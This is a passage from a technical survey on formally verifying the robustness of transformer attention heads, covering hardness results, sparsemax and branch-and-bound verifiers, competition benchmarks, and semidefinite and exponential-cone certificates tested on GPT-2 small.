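The theorem applies to every polynomial-time verifier, however good its relaxation. It doesn't apply to branch and bound, which may take exponential time. It also doesn't show that trained attention heads are hard to verify, because the difficult cases are built from graphs and real heads may be much easier. It doesn't rule out a method that always comes within 1% of the output's range. It also doesn't cover small perturbations that barely change the scores, for which the conic certificates in the next section can be very accurate.

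Both hardness proofs encode the two groups of points in the corners of boxes, so they do not apply to balls. If two tokens move in balls centred at zero and their values are fixed, the largest score is the product of the two radii and the largest singular value of the score matrix, which is easy to compute. It remains open whether the problem is hard for balls when there are more keys or the values vary. The answer matters for text models because verifiers often let a word's embedding move within a ball.

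### Exact verification with sparsemax

A verifier that must settle every question about a whole network may take exponentially long in some cases. One established approach for ReLU networks is mixed-integer programming, in which a solver optimises over both real-valued and integer variables. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 if the ReLU's input is negative and 1 if it is positive. Once the solver has fixed these variables, the network is linear.

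Softmax doesn't fit this scheme, because no finite number of linear or quadratic pieces reproduces an exponential exactly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, therefore replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that also turns scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets any negative result to zero:

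a_j = max(s_j − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, the sparsemax threshold τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If the keys with positive weights are known, τ is the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by the number of those keys. Sparsemax is therefore piecewise linear, and integer variables can select the right piece. Liao and colleagues' encoding uses one set of variables to sort the scores and another to mark how many of the sorted scores get a positive weight.

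Attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, so the program also contains quadratic constraints. The solver searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the size of that perturbation is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Most verifiers only check whether a prediction is safe at one chosen radius.

The networks were very small. They were used for lane-departure warning and took 14 measurements at each of ten time steps as input. The main transformer had one layer with two attention heads, and Liao and colleagues report that their networks had about 1,600 neurons. They allowed only the last time step to change and removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. Even so, the optimisation program had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic constraints.

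On five test inputs, the basic version averaged 2,367 seconds and left some inputs unresolved after an hour. Liao and colleagues added interval bounds on each sparsemax weight, using the same corners of the score box as the constant softmax bounds. They also searched outwards from the original input in thin shells, since the nearest adversarial example is often close to it. With both changes, the average fell to 223 seconds and the longest run took 644 seconds.

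They then compared the transformer with a plain feedforward network of similar size. The transformer withstood a larger perturbation on 26 of 60 inputs and a smaller one on 32, with two ties, a split that chance alone could easily produce. A second test, with five networks of each type, 20 inputs per network and a radius of 0.01, was more decisive. The feedforward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69, although the main transformer was more accurate than its feedforward counterpart (98.3% against 97.5%).

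The matching softmax model reached 98.0%, so replacing softmax didn't reduce accuracy on this task. But an exact result for a sparsemax network doesn't apply to an existing softmax model, so anyone who wants this guarantee has to train a new network. Given these solving times, that network would probably have to be small.

### Branch and bound on softmax transformers

Branch and bound does not replace the softmax. Until 2024, verifiers used it mainly on ReLU networks, where every split is at zero and makes a neuron linear on both sides. Shi and colleagues extended it to general nonlinear functions with GenBaB, a framework that is now part of α,β-CROWN. In a vision transformer, these functions include exponentials, products, divisions and square roots as well as ReLUs.

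GenBaB first tries to verify the input with tuned linear bounds. If that fails, it proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses an intermediate quantity z that feeds a nonlinear function and whose interval is [z⁻, z⁺].
2. It splits the interval at a point p, which creates one subproblem with z in [z⁻, p] and another with z in [p, z⁺].
3. It relaxes the affected functions again over the shorter intervals and computes a new lower bound on the margin for each subproblem.
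4. It discards every subproblem with a positive bound and splits the others again.

The property is proved when no subproblems remain. A graphics processor handles many of them at once.

Shorter intervals help because the curve lies closer to the straight lines that enclose it. For an exponential, halving the interval cuts the largest gap between the curve and its chord to roughly a quarter. For a product xy, halving the interval of x halves the average gap between the product and its best bounding plane. Unlike a ReLU, neither function becomes exactly linear after a finite number of splits, so an input with a margin close to zero can require very many splits.

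Besides narrowing the relaxations, a split gives the verifier a constraint it can use in the bound itself. In the subproblem where z ≤ p, the quantity z − p is never positive, so the verifier can add any nonnegative multiple of it to a lower bound and the bound stays sound. Once z has been replaced by a linear function of the input, the added term can cancel other terms and raise the minimum over the whole input region, even though it never raises the bound at points that satisfy z ≤ p. GenBaB tunes the multiple by gradient steps, along with the slopes of the relaxation.

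The number of splits needed depends largely on which quantity GenBaB splits and where. To decide where, it looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for many possible intervals and stores them in a table. This took 746 seconds for the vision transformers and has to be done only once per model. Computing a full bound for every candidate quantity would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the bounds. It recalculates only the operations that the split directly affects, then uses linear bounds saved from the first attempt to relate the result to the input.

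Both choices improved the results in one test on a feedforward network with GELU, a smooth activation function that GPT-2 also uses. Tuned bounds without splitting verified 44 of 100 difficult images, and a basic version of branch and bound verified 64. Choosing the quantity to split more carefully raised this to 74, and adding the precomputed splitting points raised it to 82.

On vision transformers, splitting made an even larger difference. The table breaks down by model the CIFAR-10 results mentioned earlier and adds DeepT for comparison. Every pixel could change by up to 1/255, and GenBaB had 300 seconds per image:

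| Layers | Heads per layer | Images | DeepT | Tuned bounds, no splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 56 |

GenBaB settled between 73% and 90% of these images. The test left out images that plain CROWN could certify or that an attack could break, so these percentages are not certified rates for the models. This selection also puts DeepT at a disadvantage, because it might well have certified many of the easier images.

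An exact softmax solver could supply the bounds inside such a search, since each split of a score gives it a smaller score box. But after many splits, linear relaxations would probably give tighter bounds. If the pattern in the GPT-2 measurements holds, halving a small region cuts the gap of linear relaxations to about a quarter, but only halves the gap of a method that ignores the link between scores and values.

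### Attention models in the verification competitions

α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, had also won the annual competition the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For the 2025 contest, its developers addressed a weakness of GenBaB, which saves time by not recomputing the intervals of other neurons after a split. Their newer method tightens those intervals during the search and discards parts of subproblems that are already safe. On networks that prove the stability of a control system, it reduced the total running time by more than half. Kaulen and colleagues give no corresponding figure for transformers.

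In 2026, the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108; its team built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple entry that combined an attack with CROWN and α-CROWN, but did no splitting, settled 1,551. All of these tools combine several techniques, so the totals don't isolate the effect of branch and bound, but the methods that use it are clearly ahead.

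The totals say little about attention, however. The competition's main test of it, a vision transformer benchmark, supplies only 200 of the 3,618 problems across both tracks. Ladner and colleagues describe its two networks, which classify CIFAR-10 images:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
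| Accuracy | 59.8% | 62.2% |

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the first network divides it into four patches and the second into 16. The benchmark's designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which acts as a fixed linear map after training. Each network has fewer than 80,000 parameters. Tools have 100 seconds per image, again with a perturbation of 1/255. Five of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest did not enter this benchmark.

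As in the GenBaB experiments, the benchmark's designers removed images that plain CROWN could certify or that an attack could break. This makes the benchmark a poor test of soundness, because a faulty tool that declared every image safe would seldom be caught.

Another benchmark includes larger vision transformers inside networks that generate images, but only five input numbers can vary. A verifier can divide a five-dimensional region directly, but this is impractical for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Complete verifiers can therefore handle attention when the network is small or when few inputs vary. The larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks has nine attention heads in total, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

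## Bounding scores, weights and values together

The exact methods cannot handle a large attention head with a moving query, and score intervals alone can give a loose bound. Ataei constructed a certificate for a single head that also accounts for how the scores vary with one another and with the values, and proved a limit on how far its bound can be from the true worst case.

As before, Ataei bounds the head's largest output, Σ_j a_j h_j, where h_j is the contribution of token j's value. When each token can move up to a distance ρ from its nominal position, the output moves by an amount roughly proportional to ρ. A first-order gap in a certificate is also proportional to ρ, so it stays a fixed fraction of that movement however small ρ is. A second-order gap is proportional to ρ², so it becomes negligible by comparison as ρ shrinks.

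### A linear program with a first-order gap

Ataei's less compute-intensive certificate is the greedy linear program from the section on slack, which includes a limit on the total absolute change in the weights. The limit holds because, when the scores change, the absolute changes in the softmax weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and the smallest score change. Let Δ be the width of the widest score interval. Every score is within Δ/2 of the midpoint of its interval, so the absolute differences between the weights and those at the midpoints add up to at most Δ/2.

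As before, the weights must also lie in their intervals and sum to one, and each key contributes its maximum, h_j⁺. The greedy method now starts from the midpoint weights and moves attention from the keys with the smallest h_j⁺ to those with the largest. Moving 0.01 of the attention changes two weights by 0.01 each, so it uses 0.02 of the limit. The method stops when it reaches the limit or when no further transfer raises the output.

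The gap is at most Δ × R, where R is half the distance between the largest and the smallest contribution that any key can make. The proof compares the program's answer with a real input:

1. Move every token to the position where its contribution is largest. The tokens move independently, so this is an allowed input, and its output cannot exceed the true maximum.
2. The program uses the same contributions but different weights. Both sets of weights are within Δ/2 of the midpoint weights, so they differ by at most Δ in total.
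3. Both sets sum to one, so only the spread of the contributions matters. Measured from the middle of their range, the contributions are at most R in size, and the two outputs differ by at most Δ × R.

Since Δ is proportional to ρ at small radii, the gap is first-order in ρ. The number of keys does not appear in the bound. The two-key head from the section on remaining looseness shows that the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of two.

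The program is much more accurate when one key dominates. If that key's lowest score exceeds every other key's highest score by a margin γ, the gap shrinks exponentially as γ grows. With ten keys and γ = 8, the gap is at most 0.6% of the full range of the contributions.

A head with a fixed query and two keys illustrates both certificates. The first key moves by (u₁, u₂) within a disc of radius ρ, and has score 0.5u₁ and contribution 1 + 2u₂. The second key has a score and a contribution of 0. At ρ = 0.2, the first key's weight lies in [0.475, 0.525] and its contribution in [0.6, 1.4], so the linear program returns 0.525 × 1.4 = 0.735. The true maximum is 0.703, because the key cannot move the full distance in both directions at once.

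### Products as variables

To avoid combining a weight and a contribution that no single input produces together, the verifier must track their product. The contribution depends linearly on the token's movement, so the product it needs is weight times movement. A convex solver cannot handle products of variables directly, so a technique called lifting replaces each product with a new variable and limits how far that variable can differ from the true product.

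Take one weight a and one coordinate of movement u. Multiplying the vector (1, u, a) by itself gives a symmetric matrix with these rows:

(1, u, a)

(u, U, P)

(a, P, A)

For a real input, U = u², P = au and A = a². The relaxation makes U, P and A free variables but requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite if vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The matrix of a real input always satisfies this condition because it has the form xxᵀ, and vᵀ(xxᵀ)v = (v · x)², which is never negative.

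A real input's matrix also has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. That condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it. The relaxed problem still includes every real input, so its maximum is a sound upper bound. *Semidefinite optimization*, a chapter in a guide by MOSEK, the company whose solver Ataei used, drops the same condition in problems with yes-or-no choices. The matrix is called a moment matrix because its entries behave like the averages and average products of random quantities, which statisticians call moments.

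Verifiers used lifting before anyone applied it to attention. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proposed a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks that was tighter than earlier ones. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without using the relaxation.

The semidefinite condition limits how far P can be from the true product:

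(P − au)² ≤ (U − u²)(A − a²).

In statistical terms, the variances of two quantities limit their covariance. The radius gives U ≤ ρ². For A, Ataei uses the fact that a lies in a known interval [a⁻, a⁺], so (a − a⁻)(a⁺ − a) cannot be negative. Expanding this product and writing A for a² gives

A ≤ (a⁻ + a⁺)a − a⁻a⁺.

A − a² is therefore at most (a⁺ − a⁻)²/4, and the error in the product is at most ρ(a⁺ − a⁻)/2. At small radii, the width of the weight's interval, a⁺ − a⁻, is proportional to ρ, so this bound is proportional to ρ². In the two-key example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.05/2 = 0.005.

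Since a weight is between 0 and 1, the simpler limit A ≤ a is also sound, but it allows an error of up to 0.1 in the example, and that error shrinks only in proportion to ρ. Ataei tested both limits on four families of small synthetic heads. Depending on the family, the gap grew as the radius to the power 2.00 to 2.02 with the interval limit, and to the power 1.10 to 1.35 with the simpler one.

The full moment matrix contains the movements of all tokens and the weights of all keys. Its entries include products of query and key movements, so every score is a linear function of the matrix. The head's output is also a linear function of the matrix, so a single set of variables links the scores to the values.

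### The exponential between a cone and a chord

The relaxation must also connect the weights to the scores. Let

t_j = s_j − log Σ_r exp(s_r),

so that the true weight is a_j = exp(t_j). Ataei replaces this equation with two inequalities.

The inequality a_j ≥ exp(t_j) needs no approximation, because the points on or above the exponential curve form a convex set. A solver can represent it with the exponential cone, which MOSEK's *Exponential cone optimization* defines as the triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) with

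x₁ ≥ x₂ exp(x₃/x₂) and x₂ > 0,

together with the limiting points where x₂ = 0. It is a cone because multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor preserves the inequality. Setting x₂ = 1 leaves x₁ ≥ exp(x₃), so requiring (a_j, 1, t_j) to lie in the cone is the same as requiring a_j ≥ exp(t_j). Modern solvers accept exponential cones and semidefinite matrices in the same problem.

The opposite inequality, a_j ≤ exp(t_j), does not describe a convex set. If two points lie on the curve, the point halfway between them lies above it. The relaxation therefore uses the chord of the exponential over the interval of t_j as the upper limit. If that interval has width w, the chord lies above the curve by at most

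(w²/8) × a_j⁺,

where a_j⁺ is the largest possible weight. In the two-key example w is 0.1, and the chord overstates the first weight by at most 0.0006. Since w is at most 2Δ, this error is also second-order.

### Which keys' slack matters

The chord allows the weight of key j to exceed exp(t_j) by some amount d_j. How much this loosens the bound depends on the key's contribution, because the weights must still sum to one.

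For example, suppose that three keys contribute 1, 0 and 4, and that the exponentials are 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095. They add up to 0.95, so the relaxation has 0.05 of attention left to assign. True softmax would scale all three up in proportion, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an output of 1. The relaxation can put the 0.05 on any key whose chord leaves enough room:

| Key that receives the extra 0.05 | Its contribution | Relaxed output | Change from the true output |
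|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.15 | +0.15 |

In each case, the change is 0.05 times the difference between the key's contribution and the true output. Ataei proves this as an identity for any number of keys:

relaxed output − softmax output = Σ_j d_j (h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the average of the contributions under the true softmax weights. Slack therefore raises the bound only on keys that contribute more than the output itself. The largest possible effect comes from a greedy calculation that assigns the extra attention to the highest contributions first, up to each chord's limit.

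The GPT-2 tests below support this account. Over 6,442 cases, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the total chord slack and 0.93 with the slack weighted by contribution. A rank correlation of 1 means the cases fall in the same order on both measures. In heads that concentrate their attention on a few keys, most of the slack was on keys with little attention and low contributions, where it does not widen the gap.

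### The second-order guarantee

Ataei's main theorem bounds the gap of the semidefinite relaxation by the sum of three terms:

- the chord slack, weighted by contribution as above;
- η × R, where η is the largest amount that the product of query and key movements can add to or subtract from a score;
- half the sum, over all keys, of the width of the weight's interval times the largest change in the key's contribution.

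The proof starts from any solution of the relaxed problem and takes the token movements in its first row. These movements form an allowed input, so the relaxed output can be compared with the output for that input. The two can differ because of the chords, errors in the query–key products and errors in the weight–movement products. Each source contributes one of the three terms, and each term shrinks in proportion to ρ². If the query is fixed, η is zero.

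A verifier can compute all three terms, and so bound the gap, before it solves the relaxation. As with the linear program, the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of keys.

In the two-key example, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about 0.011 at ρ = 0.2. Ataei solved this example at several radii, and the actual gap was between 0.0080ρ² and 0.0122ρ². The table compares it with the gap of the linear program:

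| Radius ρ | True maximum | Gap, linear program | Gap, semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7030 | 0.0320 | at most 0.0005 |
| 0.0125 | 0.5126 | 0.0015 | at most 0.000002 |

Ataei also proves that the gap in this example is at least about 0.0077ρ² as the radius shrinks, so no sharper analysis of this relaxation could guarantee a gap of higher order. But on the earlier two-key head, whose first key moves along a line, the relaxation returns the exact answer to within the solver's precision.

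The order also determines how much the usable radius must shrink to reduce the guaranteed gap. Halving the gap requires dividing the radius by about 1.4 for the semidefinite relaxation and by 2 for the linear program.

### Solver error and score splitting

Semidefinite solvers stop when they are close to the optimum, so the upper bound they return can be slightly too low. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the returned value was not a sound bound in 230 of 60,154 problems, because an allowed input attained an output above it, by up to 0.00066.

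Ataei fixed this with duality, which derives an upper bound by adding up the constraints with suitable multipliers. Suppose the problem is to maximise x subject to 3x ≤ 2, where x is known to lie between 0 and 1. The exact multiplier is 1/3, which gives x ≤ 2/3. A solver might return 0.333 instead and report 0.333 × 2 = 0.666, which is too low. But 0.333(2 − 3x) is never negative, so adding it to x gives a sound bound:

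x ≤ x + 0.333(2 − 3x) = 0.666 + 0.001x ≤ 0.667.

The known range of x covers the error left by the imprecise multiplier. Ataei's safe bound uses the known ranges of the variables to cover this kind of error for the whole semidefinite program. On GPT-2, the bound was typically only 0.0000002 above the solver's own dual value. It is valid for any multipliers of the right sign, so the solver could stop at a looser tolerance and run five times faster. The bound allows for rounding, but Ataei did not compute it in interval arithmetic, so it is not a fully formal proof.

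The final certificate is the smaller of the safe bound and the linear program's answer. We call it the conic certificate here.

If the certificate is too loose, the verifier can split the interval of one score, solve the relaxation for each half and keep the larger bound. Shorter intervals bring the chords closer to the exponential, so enough splits make the gap as small as desired when the query is fixed. If the query moves, the guarantee still includes the term η × R, which does not shrink.

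Splitting the score of the key with the most chord slack often achieves little, because that key may contribute little to the output. Ataei's rule instead calculates the theorem's error bound for both halves of every possible split and picks the split whose larger bound is smallest. On 72 GPT-2 heads at a radius of 1%, with up to 24 semidefinite problems per head, this rule left a median gap of 1.3% of the output's range, compared with 2.9% for splitting by slack.

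### Why bound propagation adds up separate maxima

Bound propagation relaxes one operation at a time. Ataei analyses how much this loosens the bounds on the part of a function that remains after subtracting its linear approximation at the nominal input. This remainder and its slope are both zero at the nominal input, so only curvature is left.

The earlier example of a 64-coordinate inner product is one instance of a general result. Suppose that the remainder is a sum of terms, one per operation, and that the inputs of each operation range over a box centred on their nominal values. A verifier puts a plane above each term and adds up the planes. The proof that this must be loose has three steps:

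1. A plane's value at the centre of a box is the average of its values at any two opposite corners. Since the plane lies above the term at both corners, its value at the centre is at least the average of the term's two corner values.
2. The nominal input is at the centre of every box at once. The sum of the planes there is at least the sum of these averages, although the true remainder is zero.
3. The verifier's bound is the largest value of the summed planes over all inputs, so it is at least their value at the nominal input.

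The bound is therefore a sum of separate maxima, while the truth is one joint maximum.

For operations that curve upwards at a constant rate, the cost has a simple formula. Suppose operation o has curvature κ_o and its input changes by g_o · δ when the network's input moves by δ. The remainder is then ½ δᵀQδ, with

Q = Σ_o κ_o g_o g_oᵀ.

The eigenvalues of Q are its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A movement of length ρ has the largest effect when it goes entirely in the direction of largest curvature, so the true maximum is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Bounding the operations separately gives at least ½ρ² times the trace of Q, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. This is at least the true maximum multiplied by the effective rank, which is the ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue. The effective rank is 1 if all the curvature is in one direction, and it equals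 the number of directions if the curvature is spread evenly.

Layer normalisation is an extreme case. It divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which is the square root of their variance. In GPT-2 small, each vector has d = 768 coordinates. If the vector moves by at most ρ, the second-order part of the change in variance is at most ρ²/d. Any one centred coordinate can change by almost ρ, so bounding the 768 squared changes separately and averaging them gives (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is 767 times as large.

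Tuning the slopes cannot remove this loss, because the proof holds for a plane of any slope above the term. For networks with several layers, Ataei shows that the same lower limit applies to leading order if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks. This is consistent with measurements on 1,152 GPT-2 cases, where running α-CROWN for 20 to 500 iterations changed the median ratio of its gap to the conic certificate's gap by less than 0.1%.

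The theorem does not apply directly to an attention head's whole output, which has a linear part that CROWN handles well. Ataei says CROWN's looseness on single heads is consistent with the theorem, but does not claim that the theorem proves it.

Researchers had already found a related limit for ReLU networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put existing verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds it allows. These bounds were not much closer than those of the fast verifiers to what attacks could achieve. Ataei calls the sum-of-maxima result a second-order counterpart of that barrier.

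*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much looser the bounds on complete ReLU networks become when ReLU inputs are treated separately and the perturbation is limited in Euclidean length. Suppose the inputs x_i to 100 ReLUs together form a point in a ball of radius ρ centred at zero. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, an upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs needs an upper bound on the sum of the |x_i|. Treating the inputs separately lets each |x_i| reach ρ, for a total of 100ρ, but the sum is at most 10ρ anywhere in the ball. With n inputs, separate treatment overestimates the largest possible sum of the |x_i| by a factor of √n.

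Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes that CROWN chooses and recalculate only the constant term, so that the bound holds on the ball but need not hold on the box around it. The new constant comes from a semidefinite relaxation with a closed-form solution, which adds one adjustable number per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies) rose from 2.5% with α-CROWN to 63.5%. A much simpler method, which multiplies together a crude sensitivity limit for each layer, reached 47.5% at the same radius. Chiu and colleagues did not test attention, but their results show that a verifier can recover some of the precision lost through separate treatment without solving a large semidefinite program.

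### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei ran the conic certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the same heads as in the comparison in the section on slack, using five ordinary sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. For the table, the query was at position four, counting from zero, so each head attended to five tokens. Radii are again percentages of the length of each token's normalised vector, and Ataei bounded the output along its own nominal direction.

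Each row gives median gaps over 720 cases, as a percentage of the output's attainable range. The last column gives the median per-case ratio of CROWN's gap to the conic certificate's.

| Query token | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate | CROWN ÷ conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% | 4.4 |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 4.5 |
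| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% | 4.7 |
| Perturbed | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7.8 |
| Perturbed | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 8.6 |
| Perturbed | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% | 11.8 |
| Perturbed | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% | 22.2 |

The conic certificate was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. For query perturbations with a radius of 1%, CROWN's median gap was more than twice the output's range, so its bound was of little use. The conic certificate's median gap was about a tenth of the range. Interval bound propagation was far looser than either, with median gaps of 5.7 to 19 times the range.

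The conic gap grew as the radius to the power of 2.04 with a fixed query and 2.05 with a moving one, as the theorem predicts. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap grew at about the same rate and stayed four to five times as large as the conic gap. With a moving query, the ratio of CROWN's gap to the conic gap increased with the radius.

Accuracy fell when Ataei added query positions eight and twelve, where the head reads 9 and 13 tokens. With a perturbed query and a radius of 1%, the median gap over all three positions was 13.5%, and only 37% of cases had a gap of at most a tenth of the range. At a radius of 0.1%, which Ataei tested only at position four, every case had a gap that small.

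These radii are small because GPT-2's attention is very sensitive to changes in its normalised tokens. At a radius of 1%, the widest interval for an attention weight typically allowed the weight to change by a factor of 14. Only two of the 6,480 cases with a perturbed query had a key that was certain to dominate, so the linear program's exponential accuracy for dominant keys hardly ever applied.

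Ataei tested the sum-of-maxima theory separately on the remainders of GPT-2 blocks, using the 132 cases described in the section on remaining looseness. The theory predicts CROWN's looseness from only the curvatures at the nominal input. The predicted and actual looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 over the 96 cases with radii up to 0.1%, and 0.90 over all 132 cases. The predicted looseness ranged from 33 to 722 across the 132 cases.

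Two effects produce the median of 140 given earlier. Counting every direction of curvature at once contributes a factor equal to the effective rank, which had a median of 11. There is a further factor of about 14 because separate bounds cannot cancel positive curvature against negative curvature and treat the two factors of each product as if they always moved together.

### Costs and limits

At position four, the conic certificate took a median of 10 seconds per head with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a moving one. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7. With a fixed query, the exact solver from the previous section is a better choice, since it finds the true maximum in a median of 0.13 seconds. The conic certificate is useful mainly when the query moves, because exact solutions may then take exponential time.

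The amount of computation grows quickly with context length, because the moment matrix contains the products of all pairs of movements. Ataei reduced the matrix's size without losing accuracy by tracking only the part of each movement that the head can read. A head in GPT-2 small reads a 768-coordinate token through a query, a key and a value of 64 coordinates each, so 192 coordinates are enough, which cuts the number of matrix entries by a factor of about sixteen. Even so, the median time with a moving query rose from 22 seconds at position four to 115 at position eight and 382 at position twelve. At 382 seconds per head, bounding all 144 heads in sequence for one 13-token context would take about 15 hours.

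A smaller relaxation would keep the second-order guarantee. The proof uses only the parts of the moment matrix that involve the query, one key and that key's weight. It would therefore be enough to require each of these parts, rather than the whole matrix, to be positive semidefinite, and the problem's size would grow only linearly with the number of keys. Ataei did not measure how much accuracy this would lose in practice.

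The published tests bound one attention head at a time and do not certify the robustness of a whole network. They assume that every token the head reads moves independently in its own ball. That assumption fails after the first layer, so a verifier would have to enclose the tokens' joint movements in such balls, which would lose some accuracy. It would also need bounds on the feedforward layers and layer normalisation that treat many operations together, which Ataei leaves to future work. For tokens that move in boxes, the hardness results rule out an efficient method that is always accurate once the scores can vary by a moderate amount.

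Ataei suggests changing the model instead of the verifier. The constant that multiplies ρ² in the guarantee is an explicit function of a head's weights and is differentiable almost everywhere, so training could penalise heads that are hard to certify. Ataei did not try this, so it is unknown how much accuracy such a model would lose.
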